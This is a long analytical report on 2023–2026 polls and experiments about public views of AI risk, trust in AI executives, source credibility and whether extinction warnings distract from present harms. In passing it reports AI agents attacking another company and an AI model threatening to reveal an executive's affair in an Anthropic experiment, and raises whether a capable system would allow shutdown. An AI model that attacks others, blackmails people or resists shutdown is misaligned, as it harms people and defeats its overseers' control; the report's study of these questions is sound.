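Roser quotes Quinnipiac's question: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Because it asks about what "could potentially" happen, a person can answer "very concerned" while thinking the event unlikely. A mother may be very concerned that a car could hit her son on the way to school and still send him because she doesn't expect it to happen.

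People's concern depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. The median AI researcher in the 2023 AI Impacts survey put the chance of extinction or something similar at 5 per cent, and anybody who believes that has good reason to be very concerned. The 73 per cent therefore includes both people who expect a catastrophe and people who think it is a remote possibility, and the answers don't show how many are in each group.

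Public First's question comes closer to measuring what people expect, but its categories are vague. One person might call a 1-in-100 chance of the end of humanity a moderate risk, while another might use the word only for a 1-in-3 chance. Asking for a number would not solve this, because wording affects numerical answers too. In the experiment that Katja Grace described, members of the public gave far lower estimates after seeing examples of rare events.

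News reports and pollsters often blur these distinctions. The Express Tribune's headline about a "majority" who see a risk is accurate, but the majority depends on adding the "moderate" answers to the "significant" and "almost certain" ones. The article then rounds the total of 63 per cent up to "about two-thirds". Roser describes Quinnipiac's 73 per cent as the share who "believe there is a risk" that AI could threaten humanity's survival. This is fair if a risk means any chance above zero, but a hurried reader may think it means most Americans consider the threat likely.

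Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) leaves out part of Quinnipiac's question, which asked whether AI would do more harm than good. Someone who expects AI to harm her a little and help her a lot would have answered "more good than harm", so the poll did not measure how many people expect AI to harm them, and that number could be higher than the headline implies.

The pattern is reversed for jobs, where many people expect losses without being personally worried. In Pew's June survey, 71 per cent thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. Gallup asked about the next ten years and got 79 per cent. Yet Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reported that only 41 per cent of people in work were worried about losing their own job or some of their hours to AI. Quinnipiac University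 Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found the same contrast between the country's jobs and respondents' own.

### Who answers the survey

The four surveys in the table used probability samples, in which pollsters choose people at random from the population, for example by dialling random telephone numbers or writing to random addresses. Many quicker and cheaper polls use opt-in panels, which anyone may join. Pollsters then weight the answers, so that if too few young men reply, each one who does counts for more. In a May survey with the polling firm YouGov, CBS News (2026) weighted by gender, age, race, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election. Weighting cannot correct for everything that makes people join a panel, such as having a lot of spare time or liking computers.

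Roser excluded opt-in polls from his comparison, citing one in which 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew put the question to a probability sample and found 3 per cent.

Errors this large mostly distort the figures for answers that few people would honestly give. If one person in ten on a panel clicks "yes" or "no" at random to finish quickly, a view held by 3 per cent of the public will appear to have nearly 8 per cent support. A view held by 60 per cent will appear to have 59 per cent, which is close enough for most purposes.

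Two polls found that a clear majority of Americans think AI is moving too fast. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports 71 per cent in a YouGov poll for the Economist in May. AP and NORC found 64 per cent in September. The polls differ in date and in sampling, since YouGov draws on a panel of volunteers and NORC on a random sample.

Public First's finding that 17 per cent of respondents said AI was almost certain to destroy humanity calls for more caution. If the firm used an opt-in panel, as pollsters often do when they need results in three days, some of those people may have been joking or not reading the questions. The poll's margin of error, 2.2 points either way, covers only chance variation in who was sampled, not careless answers or the wording of the questions.

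### Extinction among other worries

Respondents to the September Quinnipiac poll also chose which of two dangers concerned them more. Fifty-two per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded that Americans were "much more worried" about misuse. But the figures show only how many people were more worried about misuse, not how much more worried they were. Someone who was terrified of both dangers and slightly more afraid of misuse would count among the 52 per cent.

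Concern about losing control of AI is more common in polls that ask about each worry separately. AP and NORC asked how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that about eight in ten adults thought keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many thought the same of protecting workers. Most also wanted the government to limit environmental harm. Respondents could rate every goal extremely important, so the poll does not show which they would give up first.

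Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the reporters that his main concern was job losses, including his own. He imagined self-driving trucks running up and down the motorway day and night. If Quinnipiac had asked whether he was also concerned about human survival, he might well have said yes, but jobs came to mind first.

Answers that people give in their own words show which worries are on their minds better than choices from a pollster's list do. In Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future*, people who answered this way often mentioned deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings), false information and the difficulty of telling what is real. Others feared that people would stop thinking for themselves.

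Prompting people with statements about AI can raise agreement with both favourable and unfavourable ones. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5 per cent of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7 per cent agreed that it would have valuable ones. These figures total 121.2 per cent, so at least 21 per cent of respondents must have agreed with both statements. YouGov (2026) let 1,099 adult citizens choose as many feelings about AI as they liked in a survey that ended on 2 April. Fifty-four per cent chose "cautious" and 47 per cent chose "concerned". Pew does not offer "cautious", and some of its concerned respondents might have preferred that milder word.

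Many people worry about several of AI's effects on everyday life. Balara (2026) reported for Fox News in April that 63 per cent of voters thought AI hurt privacy, 56 per cent thought it hurt job creation and 42 per cent thought it hurt the national economy. Only 30 per cent thought it hurt their own lives, while 26 per cent thought it helped. Quinnipiac's 2025 survey found widespread concern about what AI would do to the youngest generation. In Annenberg's February and March survey, 48 per cent expected AI to damage mental health and 43 per cent expected it to damage relations with China. Medicine was the main exception, with 57 per cent expecting a positive effect on research and discoveries.

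These lists differ too much to combine into one ranking. Extinction can come near the top when a pollster asks about it directly, but may hardly be mentioned when people choose their own subject. The order may not matter much for policy, though. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 per cent of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Since 25 per cent were unconcerned about human survival, at least 11 per cent must have supported the standards without that concern. Fear of fraud or bad medical advice is reason enough to want them.

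### Why some people reject the extinction statement

In a survey by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, 59 per cent of Americans agreed with the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, which listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and 26 per cent disagreed. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, also by Rethink Priorities, put the statement to a new sample and asked people to explain their answers. This time 31.2 per cent disagreed. The researchers sorted the explanations into themes, and one explanation could contain several.

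The most common explanation, given by 36 per cent of these people, was that other problems mattered more. Many objected to the comparison with nuclear war, and others brought up climate change, including one who mentioned the "earth literally being on fire". Younger people gave this explanation more often than older people (43.3 per cent compared with 27.8 per cent). Someone can rank AI below other problems and still think it is dangerous and want governments to do something about it.

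Only 23.4 per cent of those who disagreed, or about 7 per cent of everyone in the survey, wrote that AI would not cause extinction. More may have believed it without writing it. Some of them still worried about governments using AI as a tool.

Another 21.6 per cent thought AI was not a threat yet. One respondent said that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't reliably take down text messages. Another remembered writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and observed that everyone was still here 39 years later. Rethink Priorities was struck by how many people moved straight from "it cannot do this now" to "we need not worry now". This reasoning assumes there will be enough time to prepare once the danger is obvious. People who gave this explanation in 2023 may have changed their minds since, because the AI of 2026 can do far more than Siri could.

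A further 8.8 per cent trusted that people would stay in control. Some of them thought a machine could do only what it was programmed to do. That is mistaken. OpenAI, for example, had not programmed its agents to attack Hugging Face. One asked why nobody could just shut the computer off, which is a good question, and much of the experts' debate is about whether a capable system would let people do that.

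Equal numbers of people mentioned AI's benefits and control. Five per cent thought AI was not clever or conscious enough to do harm, and 2.9 per cent dismissed the idea as science fiction. Almost no respondents accused the people giving warnings of following an ideology or having a commercial motive, but they were explaining their view of one sentence, not of the people who signed it.

### Britain, China and the researchers

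Americans seem to be gloomier about AI than people in some other countries. In 2023 Britain's Office for National Statistics found that 28 per cent of the public thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, while 57 per cent thought the benefits were greater or the two were balanced. In the same year 40 per cent of Americans told Gallup that AI did more harm than good. The comparison is reasonable because both surveys offered a middle answer, though the British one used the word "risks" and Gallup used "harm", and both are now three years old.

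The contrast with China is much larger. In the poll that David Sacks cited in 2025, people in China were more than twice as likely as Americans to expect more good than harm from AI. But 39 per cent of Americans in that poll held this view, compared with 9 per cent in Gallup's 2026 survey, so comparing the Chinese result with Gallup's figure would be misleading. Countries are best compared within a single survey, where everyone answers the same question.

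The British figures can also be compared with the views of people who work on AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the University College London survey that found existential risk was not researchers' main worry. The team wrote to 99,516 people who had published AI papers and analysed 4,260 replies. Where possible, they copied their questions from surveys of the British public. The paper was published in March 2026, but the researchers answered in June and July 2024, before most of the events that revived the argument about extinction.

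The two groups disagreed most about AI's benefits. Eighty-seven per cent of the researchers thought the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks, compared with 57 per cent of the public. Fewer than 1 per cent of researchers thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36 per cent of the public. That 36 per cent is higher than the 28 per cent of the public who thought the risks outweighed the benefits. Apparently some people see no good in AI but still do not think its risks are greater, or they read the two questions differently.

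The public and the researchers chose the same top three harms: disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime. The public put worse customer service fourth, while the researchers chose less social contact. A separate study by Luye Bao and colleagues, which O'Donovan and colleagues describe, found that 40.9 per cent of scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21.2 per cent of the public. So researchers may be more hopeful than the public without being much less aware of what could go wrong.

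O'Donovan and colleagues emphasise that only 3 per cent of researchers (3.4 per cent before rounding) named existential risk when asked for the one thing that worried them most. That share is less small relative to the other answers, which were sorted into 51 categories. The largest category, malicious use, had only 10.6 per cent, and jobs, a leading public worry in most surveys, had 7.1 per cent. Two related categories were counted separately: "alignment and control", with 4 per cent, and "disempowerment", with 1 per cent. Together with existential risk, they account for at most 8.4 per cent of researchers, about the share who named misinformation. The total could be lower because an answer could fall into more than one category.

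The team acknowledges that the sample has limits. The survey was only in English, more than three-quarters of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond. The researchers came from 92 countries and the public from one, but the team checked the researchers based in Britain and found no substantial differences on the major issues.

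O'Donovan and colleagues want policymakers to work on harms that already clearly concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. Their survey gives good reason to take disinformation and cybercrime seriously. It gives less reason to set extinction aside, because by September 2026 most Americans were concerned about that too, at least when pollsters asked them about it.

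## Whom does the public trust about AI, and does the messenger matter?

In a Quinnipiac University poll in September 2026, 73 per cent of Americans were concerned about human survival. In the same poll, 3 per cent had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21 per cent had some, 29 per cent did not have much and 45 per cent had none.

Other pollsters have found similar results. *Key finding* (Ludwig, 2026) reported that 33 per cent of American adults had confidence in technology leaders in November, a lower share than for the other groups in the survey. The question covered technology leaders in general, some of whom have little to do with AI, so the result does not mean that trust had risen since September. Americans have far more confidence in scientists. In January 2026 Pew Research Center reported that 77 per cent had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in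 the public's best interests.

People who distrust AI companies do not necessarily trust the government to regulate AI. The Next Web (2026) reported Pew's finding that 59 per cent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly, and 67 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. In Britain, YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that most people had a negative opinion of AI firms, though tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular.

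### The leaders by name

The phrase "leaders of AI companies" is vague, and many people could not name such a leader. In April 2026 half of American adults were not familiar with Dario Amodei, according to *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026), by the polling firm Verasight. Verasight published other results from the same survey of 2,000 people in *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* and *Americans have a negative view of Elon Musk*. The table adds figures for Musk from Pew Research Center and for Mark Zuckerberg from a poll for the advocacy group Tech Oversight (2026).

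| Leader | Poll, 2026 | Favourable | Unfavourable | Neither | Did not know him or had no opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | Verasight, April | 34% | 47% | 16% | 2% |
| Musk | Pew Research Center, January | 38% | 58% | Not offered | 3% |
| Zuckerberg | Tech Oversight, January | 34% | 49% | Not offered | 18% |
| Altman | Verasight, April | 18% | 28% | 24% | 31% |
| Amodei | Verasight, April | 12% | 13% | 24% | 50% |

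Musk looks more unpopular in Pew's poll than in Verasight's, probably in large part because Verasight offered a middle answer. Among people who took a side in Verasight's survey, 48 per cent liked Amodei, 42 per cent liked Musk and 39 per cent liked Altman. All these polls came before September 2026, when Amodei was in the news for weeks, so more people have probably formed an opinion of him since.

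The best figures on how the parties differ in their views of named leaders are older. *How Americans view Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg* (Sakla, 2025) reported a Pew Research Center survey from early 2025 in which two-thirds of Americans had an unfavourable view of Zuckerberg. Majorities of both parties disliked him, whereas most Republicans liked Musk and most Democrats did not. These were opinions of each man overall, including his politics, so people who admire Musk for his rockets may not want his advice on AI.

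In August 2026, CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 whom they trusted to act responsibly on AI. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that 71 per cent did not trust Zuckerberg, 70 per cent did not trust Musk and 69 per cent did not trust Altman. Musk has warned about AI since 2014, while Zuckerberg has spent much of that time playing down the danger. If giving warnings greatly helped or hurt a leader's reputation, we might expect the figures for these two men to differ by more than one point, though plenty else affects what people think of them.

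Gizmodo put distrust of Amodei in the same poll at about 75 per cent. It gave the same rounded figure for Altman, so the number is too rough for a ranking. It may also overstate how many young people have anything against Amodei. TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026) reported that 31 per cent trusted Altman, 30 per cent Musk and 29 per cent Zuckerberg. For each of them, the shares who did and did not trust him add up to exactly 100 per cent, which leaves no separate share for people who didn't know who he was. Young people who had never heard of Amodei would probably not say they trusted him, even if they had nothing against him.

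### Clever but careless

People may distrust somebody because they think he lies, because they think he is incompetent or because they think he is reckless. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, tried to separate such judgements. Between 2023 and 2025 they asked a probability sample of American adults about AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general, and compared the answers on five measures:

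- credibility, or whether people find the scientists believable;
- prudence, or whether the scientists take enough care about the effects of their work;
- unbiasedness, or whether they keep their own leanings out of their conclusions;
- self-correction, or whether they put their mistakes right;
- benefit, or whether their work does people good.

The public rated AI scientists lowest overall. The difference was due to one part of the prudence measure, the belief that AI science is causing unintended consequences. Opinions did not significantly improve from 2024 to 2025, even as AI became more familiar, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*.

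This kind of distrust could make a warning more believable. Someone who thinks AI scientists are clever and honest but careless has good reason to listen when one of them says he may lose control of what he is building, because the listener trusts his knowledge and honesty and already doubts his care. But Walter and colleagues asked about scientists, and people may think the head of a company is less honest.

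They also found that political ideology predicted opinions of AI scientists much less well than it predicted opinions of climate scientists. Walter said AI had not become politicised in the United States, "at least not yet". Since then, Republicans have overtaken Democrats in their confidence in AI to act in the public interest. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reported that 56 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans had such confidence in late 2024. By August 2026, it was 44 per cent of Democrats and 56 per cent of Republicans.

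Companies' reputations have moved in the same direction. In a ranking of 100 well-known companies by Axios and the polling firm Harris, OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in May 2026 (Axios, 2026). Anthropic ranked 15th, although half the country had not heard of its head.

### Facebook before the quarrel

Zuckerberg's company already had a problem with public trust before he called others irresponsible. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) surveyed 2,000 Americans in June 2018. Each person rated their confidence in five organisations, drawn at random from a list of 15, to develop AI. They then did the same for managing AI in the public's interest.

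About half of respondents had a fair amount or a great deal of confidence in university researchers to develop AI, and about half had that much confidence in the US military. The share was 44 per cent for technology companies in general. Facebook ranked last, and more than four in ten respondents had no confidence in it.

Facebook was already doing substantially worse than the other organisations before the Cambridge Analytica scandal and Zuckerberg's quarrel with Musk. The scandal, over a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data, is the obvious explanation for the main survey's result, because Zuckerberg had answered questions about it in Congress two months earlier. But Zhang and Dafoe had found the same pattern in a small pilot survey on 13 and 14 July 2017, nine days before Zuckerberg recorded his video about "doomsday scenarios". The pilot recruited people doing paid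 tasks on a website called Mechanical Turk, so they were not a cross-section of the country.

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 AI researchers in 2019. Like the public, the researchers trusted Facebook least among American technology companies. But researchers working in the United States trusted the US military less than the public did, rating it 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with the public's 1.56. A general's warning about AI might therefore carry more weight with the public than with AI researchers.

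### Oppenheimer and Pravda

Psychologists have studied for decades whether people believe a message more when they trust its source. They usually divide source credibility into expertise (how much the audience thinks the speaker knows) and trustworthiness (how honest it thinks the speaker is). An audience can grant a speaker one without the other. Few people doubt that Altman knows a lot about AI, for example, but they could still doubt his honesty.

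In the best-known experiment, published in 1951, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles on several topical questions, including whether an atomic submarine could be built in the near future. Each article's text was the same for every reader, but some copies named a respected source and others a dubious one. For the submarine article, these were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The students learned the facts equally well from both kinds of source, but immediately afterwards many more of them had moved towards the article's opinion if they thought a respected source had written it.

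Four weeks later the advantage had gone. Students who had read the respected sources had moved back towards their old opinions, while those who had read the dubious sources agreed with the articles more than they had at first. Psychologists call this late gain the sleeper effect. *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023) attributes it to people forgetting where they got the information. *Opinion Dynamics Model with Bounded Confidence and the Sleeper Effect* recounts that Hovland had earlier seen a similar effect in his research on a wartime film, *The Battle of Britain*.

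*Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* explains that a reader stores a message and the reason to doubt it separately, and that the link between them weakens over time. Suppose Ana Holt, the fictional head of an AI company, says that AI may escape human control, and a critic points out that she is about to sell shares. You discount her warning. A month later, you may remember the warning but forget that it came from somebody with shares to sell. If so, people forget the charge of self-interest sooner than the warning. The same forgetting would hurt a speaker like Jacob Coxon, because people may forget what he gave up. It should matter less for Musk, who is in the news so often that people have little chance to forget him.

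A credible source makes a message modestly more persuasive in the short term. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier experiments, which found an immediate effect of between 0.35 and 0.42 standard deviations. This means the average person who got the message from a credible source was more persuaded than roughly 65 per cent of those who got it from a less credible one. The size of the effect depended on how much people already knew and how firmly they held their opinions.

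A newer meta-analysis, *How Heuristic Credibility Cues Shape Perceived Credibility on Social Media*, covers 18 experiments with 14,188 people. It found that signs of credibility, such as who posted something, raised people's ratings of a post's credibility by about 0.3 standard deviations. But the experiments measured whether people found a post believable, which they can do without changing their minds.

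### Changing the name on a message about AI

Researchers have run a few experiments that vary the source of messages about AI, and the source has made little difference. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed 2,142 Americans either a short text about AI's benefits for the environment, a text about its harms, or nothing. Half of the texts came from a scientist and half from a news outlet. People then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100.

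Good news raised the rating by 20.4 points when it came from a scientist and by 20.7 when it came from the news outlet. Bad news lowered it by 28.4 and 30.4 points, respectively. The messenger affected only one of the outcomes Brodeur and colleagues measured, how much people wanted a refrigerator with AI in it, and with so many outcomes, one such result could easily be due to chance.

People may still care who is speaking. The journalist in the news version was reporting what scientists had found, so readers of both versions were relying on scientists. Neither messenger stood to make money from the message, whereas the main complaint about Altman and Amodei is that they do. Most readers also had no strong reason to reject a claim about electricity, which is easier to accept than a claim that everyone may die.

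Another experiment, described in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026), compared sources that differed much more. Researchers gave more than 1,500 Americans messages about public policies, such as whether colleges should be allowed to pay student athletes. Some labels attributed the message to an AI system and others to a human expert. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 points whichever label they carried, although most people believed the label. Perhaps readers judged the arguments on their merits, which is easier to do with college sports than with superintelligence.

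The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that tries to make the public more aware of such risks, has compared the effects of real videos and articles about AI. A CNN clip that featured Stephen Hawking did especially well, but a CNBC article that was mostly about him had unremarkable effects. Most of the CNN clip was an interview with James Barrat, a documentary film-maker who speaks well, and both items mentioned Musk. Because the speaker, the words and the medium all differed, the comparison cannot show whether Hawking's reputation or something else made the clip persuasive.

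The closest thing to a test of the technology leaders as messengers is a set of focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, in July and August 2026, in which participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run the companies, had warned of it. Liberals found that fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

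This seems odd, since Republicans think better of OpenAI than Democrats do and used to think much better of Musk. They may like the industry because they are not worried about AI. Or they may have a low opinion of Altman and Amodei that Musk's presence did not offset. The script named all three men together, so the reactions cannot show which of them helped or hurt.

For the second round, Engagious replaced the three names with the story of the attack on Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that this had a "sizable persuasive effect", and that people no longer dismissed future dangers as fearmongering. An event plausibly persuades better than an endorsement, because listeners don't have to trust Amodei to believe that OpenAI's agents attacked another company. But Engagious did not assign people to the two scripts at random, and it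 also changed the script in other ways. It openly acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the complaint that AI makes people "dumber" with one that it is dehumanising.

No published experiment seems to have taken a single warning about AI, randomly attributed it to different technology leaders and measured what readers believed afterwards. A researcher could easily do this by showing readers the same paragraph about losing control of AI under the name of Amodei, Musk, Hinton or Coxon, or under no name. If the names mattered as much as sources did in the older studies, about 130 readers per name would give her a good chance of detecting the effect. An effect a third as large would require nine times as many readers. Asking the same people again a month later would test whether the effect lasts, since the source's influence on Hovland and Weiss's students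 faded within a month.

### Worried and distrustful

Some 73 per cent of Americans share at least some of the executives' worry about human survival, and 74 per cent have little or no trust in the executives. At least 47 per cent must therefore be in both groups, so most of those who worry also distrust the executives.

Only 24 per cent of Americans had even some trust in the leaders of AI companies, so at least 49 per cent were concerned about human survival without that trust. This rules out the simplest account of how warnings work, that people believe them because they trust the leaders.

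Many people may have got their worry about AI from somewhere other than technology leaders. Engagious's participants brought up *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, though the script had mentioned Hollywood. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Amodei rejected the idea that he is to blame for the public's gloom about AI, but conceded that there are problems of trust. Half of Americans did not know who he was in April, which supports his view, but they might still have heard his warnings second-hand, under a headline about "industry leaders". *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found little strong evidence that warnings from authority figures had made the public more interested in regulating AI, but it appeared ten months before Coxon resigned.

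Distrust may also be part of the reason people worry, since a powerful technology is more frightening if they think the people controlling it are careless or greedy. The low marks for prudence in Walter's study fit this explanation, as does a Quinnipiac University Poll from March 2026 in which 76 per cent of Americans thought businesses were not open enough about how they use AI. Zhang and Dafoe cite similar research on nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small materials, in which Americans with less confidence in that industry's leaders thought the technology riskier. Yet in their own survey, trust in the organisations developing AI did not predict support for developing it. That counts somewhat against this explanation, although the survey is eight years old and people can support a technology without thinking it safe.

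People may also distrust the executives' conduct but still believe their warning. Pollsters ask whether leaders will act in the public's interest, and a person can answer no while thinking that an executive who says his own product is dangerous probably means it. This explanation does not apply to people who regard the warning as advertising. The sleeper effect could also leave people worried about AI but distrustful of its leaders, if they remember the warning and have forgotten who gave it.

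Poll totals cannot separate these explanations, but Quinnipiac asked the same people about survival and about trust, so it could easily check whether those with no trust at all in AI's leaders are also the most worried. If they are not, distrust is probably not a major source of the fear. If they are, the fear may still have come first, since people who think AI may kill them are unlikely to trust those building it.

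## What do warnings do to the people who read them?

Polls cannot show whether warnings cause worry, so researchers choose at random who reads a warning and compare the readers' answers with everyone else's.

The largest such study, Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), tested the distraction hypothesis, the idea that warnings about extinction draw attention away from the harm AI is already doing. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, had objected to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If the hypothesis is right, people who have just read about extinction should care less about biased software and lost jobs than people who have not.

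### Five headlines

Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Some people read five headlines, each with its opening lines, that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read five about present harms, five about AI's benefits, or none at all. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the sets would differ in subject but not in writing quality.

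The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not lower people's ratings of its capacity to cause present harms. In the first experiment those ratings rose by 0.18 points, so reading about one danger seems to have made people slightly more worried about the other. In the third experiment the effect on present harms was too small to distinguish from chance.

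One result did fit the distraction hypothesis. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe thought present harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 predictions before collecting their data, and with so many, three or four would pass the usual 5 per cent significance threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect. Once they corrected for this, the fall just missed the threshold. When they asked the same question in the larger third experiment, they found a rise of 0.11 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. They are right to say that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, though their title is a bit too firm.

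*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post that takes the risk of extinction from AI seriously, quotes Hoes announcing this result with a reference to "sci-fi doom". The post calls the phrase obnoxious but points out that any bias it revealed would have favoured the opposite finding.

Her participants did worry more about present harms than about catastrophe, which they thought AI was less capable of causing and less likely to cause. Yet they rated the impact of a catastrophe, if it occurred, about the same as that of present harms. This is odd, since extinction would be worse than harms such as job loss. Perhaps they were picturing something milder, or rated the impact of anything bad as high. Either way, small differences in such ratings don't deserve much weight.

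### Lawmakers' attention

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says public debate should not be "either-or". That is good advice for readers, who can worry about both dangers at once, but it is less useful to a regulator, which has to decide where to send its inspectors.

Many people who fear that warnings will distract are thinking of regulators. Britain's House of Lords said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people talk about AI, rightly treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individual readers and leaves open what happens to political agendas, funding, expertise and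 regulators' attention.

To test that version, researchers would have to count hearings, grants or inspectors' hours before and after a wave of warnings, and estimate what those counts would have been without the warnings. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported in September that Senator Sanders was convening his colleagues for a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". Senators at that briefing were not discussing electricity bills, but without the warning they might not have been discussing AI at all, in which case it drew new attention to AI instead of diverting existing attention.

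The institutional argument makes several claims, and each needs its own evidence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* sets out one version, in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. Even if the talk did bring in money, that would not show that the money makes people neglect those harms, since investors who worry about lawsuits might give the harms more attention.

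Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that some AI safety campaigners used to have the opposite worry, that taking up everyday concerns would push existential risk out of legislation. Hoes and Gilardi's design could also test whether reading about present harms makes people less worried about existential risk, since one of their groups read only about those harms. If worries about AI mostly rise together, as the first experiment suggests, campaigners on both sides have had little reason to fear that the other's subject would draw public concern away from their own.

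### A packet called Doomsday

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave people seven or eight pages to read, rather than five headlines. They mainly wanted to know whether describing AI in human terms matters, for example writing that a model "thinks" rather than "processes". They prepared articles about language models and about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products, and edited each set into two versions, one with this language and one plainer.

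The researchers also made a fifth packet, called Doomsday, to check that a single sitting could change anyone's mind. It contained extracts from a paper on catastrophic risks by the Center for AI Safety, a New York Times article about Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and an Anthropic report on experiments in which AI models turned against the company using them. In one experiment, Anthropic's own model threatened to reveal an executive's affair.

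Hou and colleagues recruited Americans through Prolific and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. The table shows how much the average answer changed on three five-point scales. A minus sign means that people viewed AI's effect on society less favorably, had less confidence in safety testing, or agreed less that humans might lose control.

| Packet | Readers | AI's effect on society | Faith in safety testing | Fear of losing control |
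|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | 175 | +0.13 | +0.18 | −0.29 |
| Language models, plainer wording | 162 | +0.13 | +0.27 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | 191 | +0.10 | +0.16 | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, plainer wording | 190 | +0.05 | +0.13 | −0.69 |
| Doomsday | 97 | −0.40 | −0.32 | −0.14 |

The human-like wording made little or no difference, while the Doomsday packet clearly made people more negative about AI. Critics who blame words like "thinks" for the public's fears may have the wrong cause, though Hou and colleagues allow that years of such language could have an effect that one sitting does not.

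Because the questions changed, the last column shows people becoming less afraid of losing control after reading about catastrophe. Beforehand, they said whether they agreed with mild statements, such as that AI can influence opinions. Afterwards they got stronger ones, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced systems off. Agreement would have fallen whatever people read in between.

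Hou and colleagues compared the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers, and the result was inconclusive. A fairer test is to compare them with the other groups. All five groups started within 0.06 points of one another on this scale, and the Doomsday group's score fell least, so the packet probably did raise the fear. The Doomsday readers also ended about half a point below the average of the other four groups on both safety testing and AI's effect on society, a larger effect than the one in the table's bottom row.

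The packet did not change people's views about jobs. Hou and colleagues asked whether AI would replace doctors, teachers and other experts, and whether people would want it to, and the Doomsday group's combined score was the same before and after. With 97 readers this is only a modest check, but it agrees with Hoes and Gilardi that reading about catastrophe did not make people forget about work.

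### An hour at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people went to hear Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

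The answers of 89 people could be matched across both rounds of the survey. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similar, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 per cent. But 61 per cent gave the same answer both times, and the average rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median jumped by 20 points because the survey offered seven ranges instead of asking for a number, and a few people moving from "40–60%" to "60–80%" was enough to put the middle answer in the higher range.

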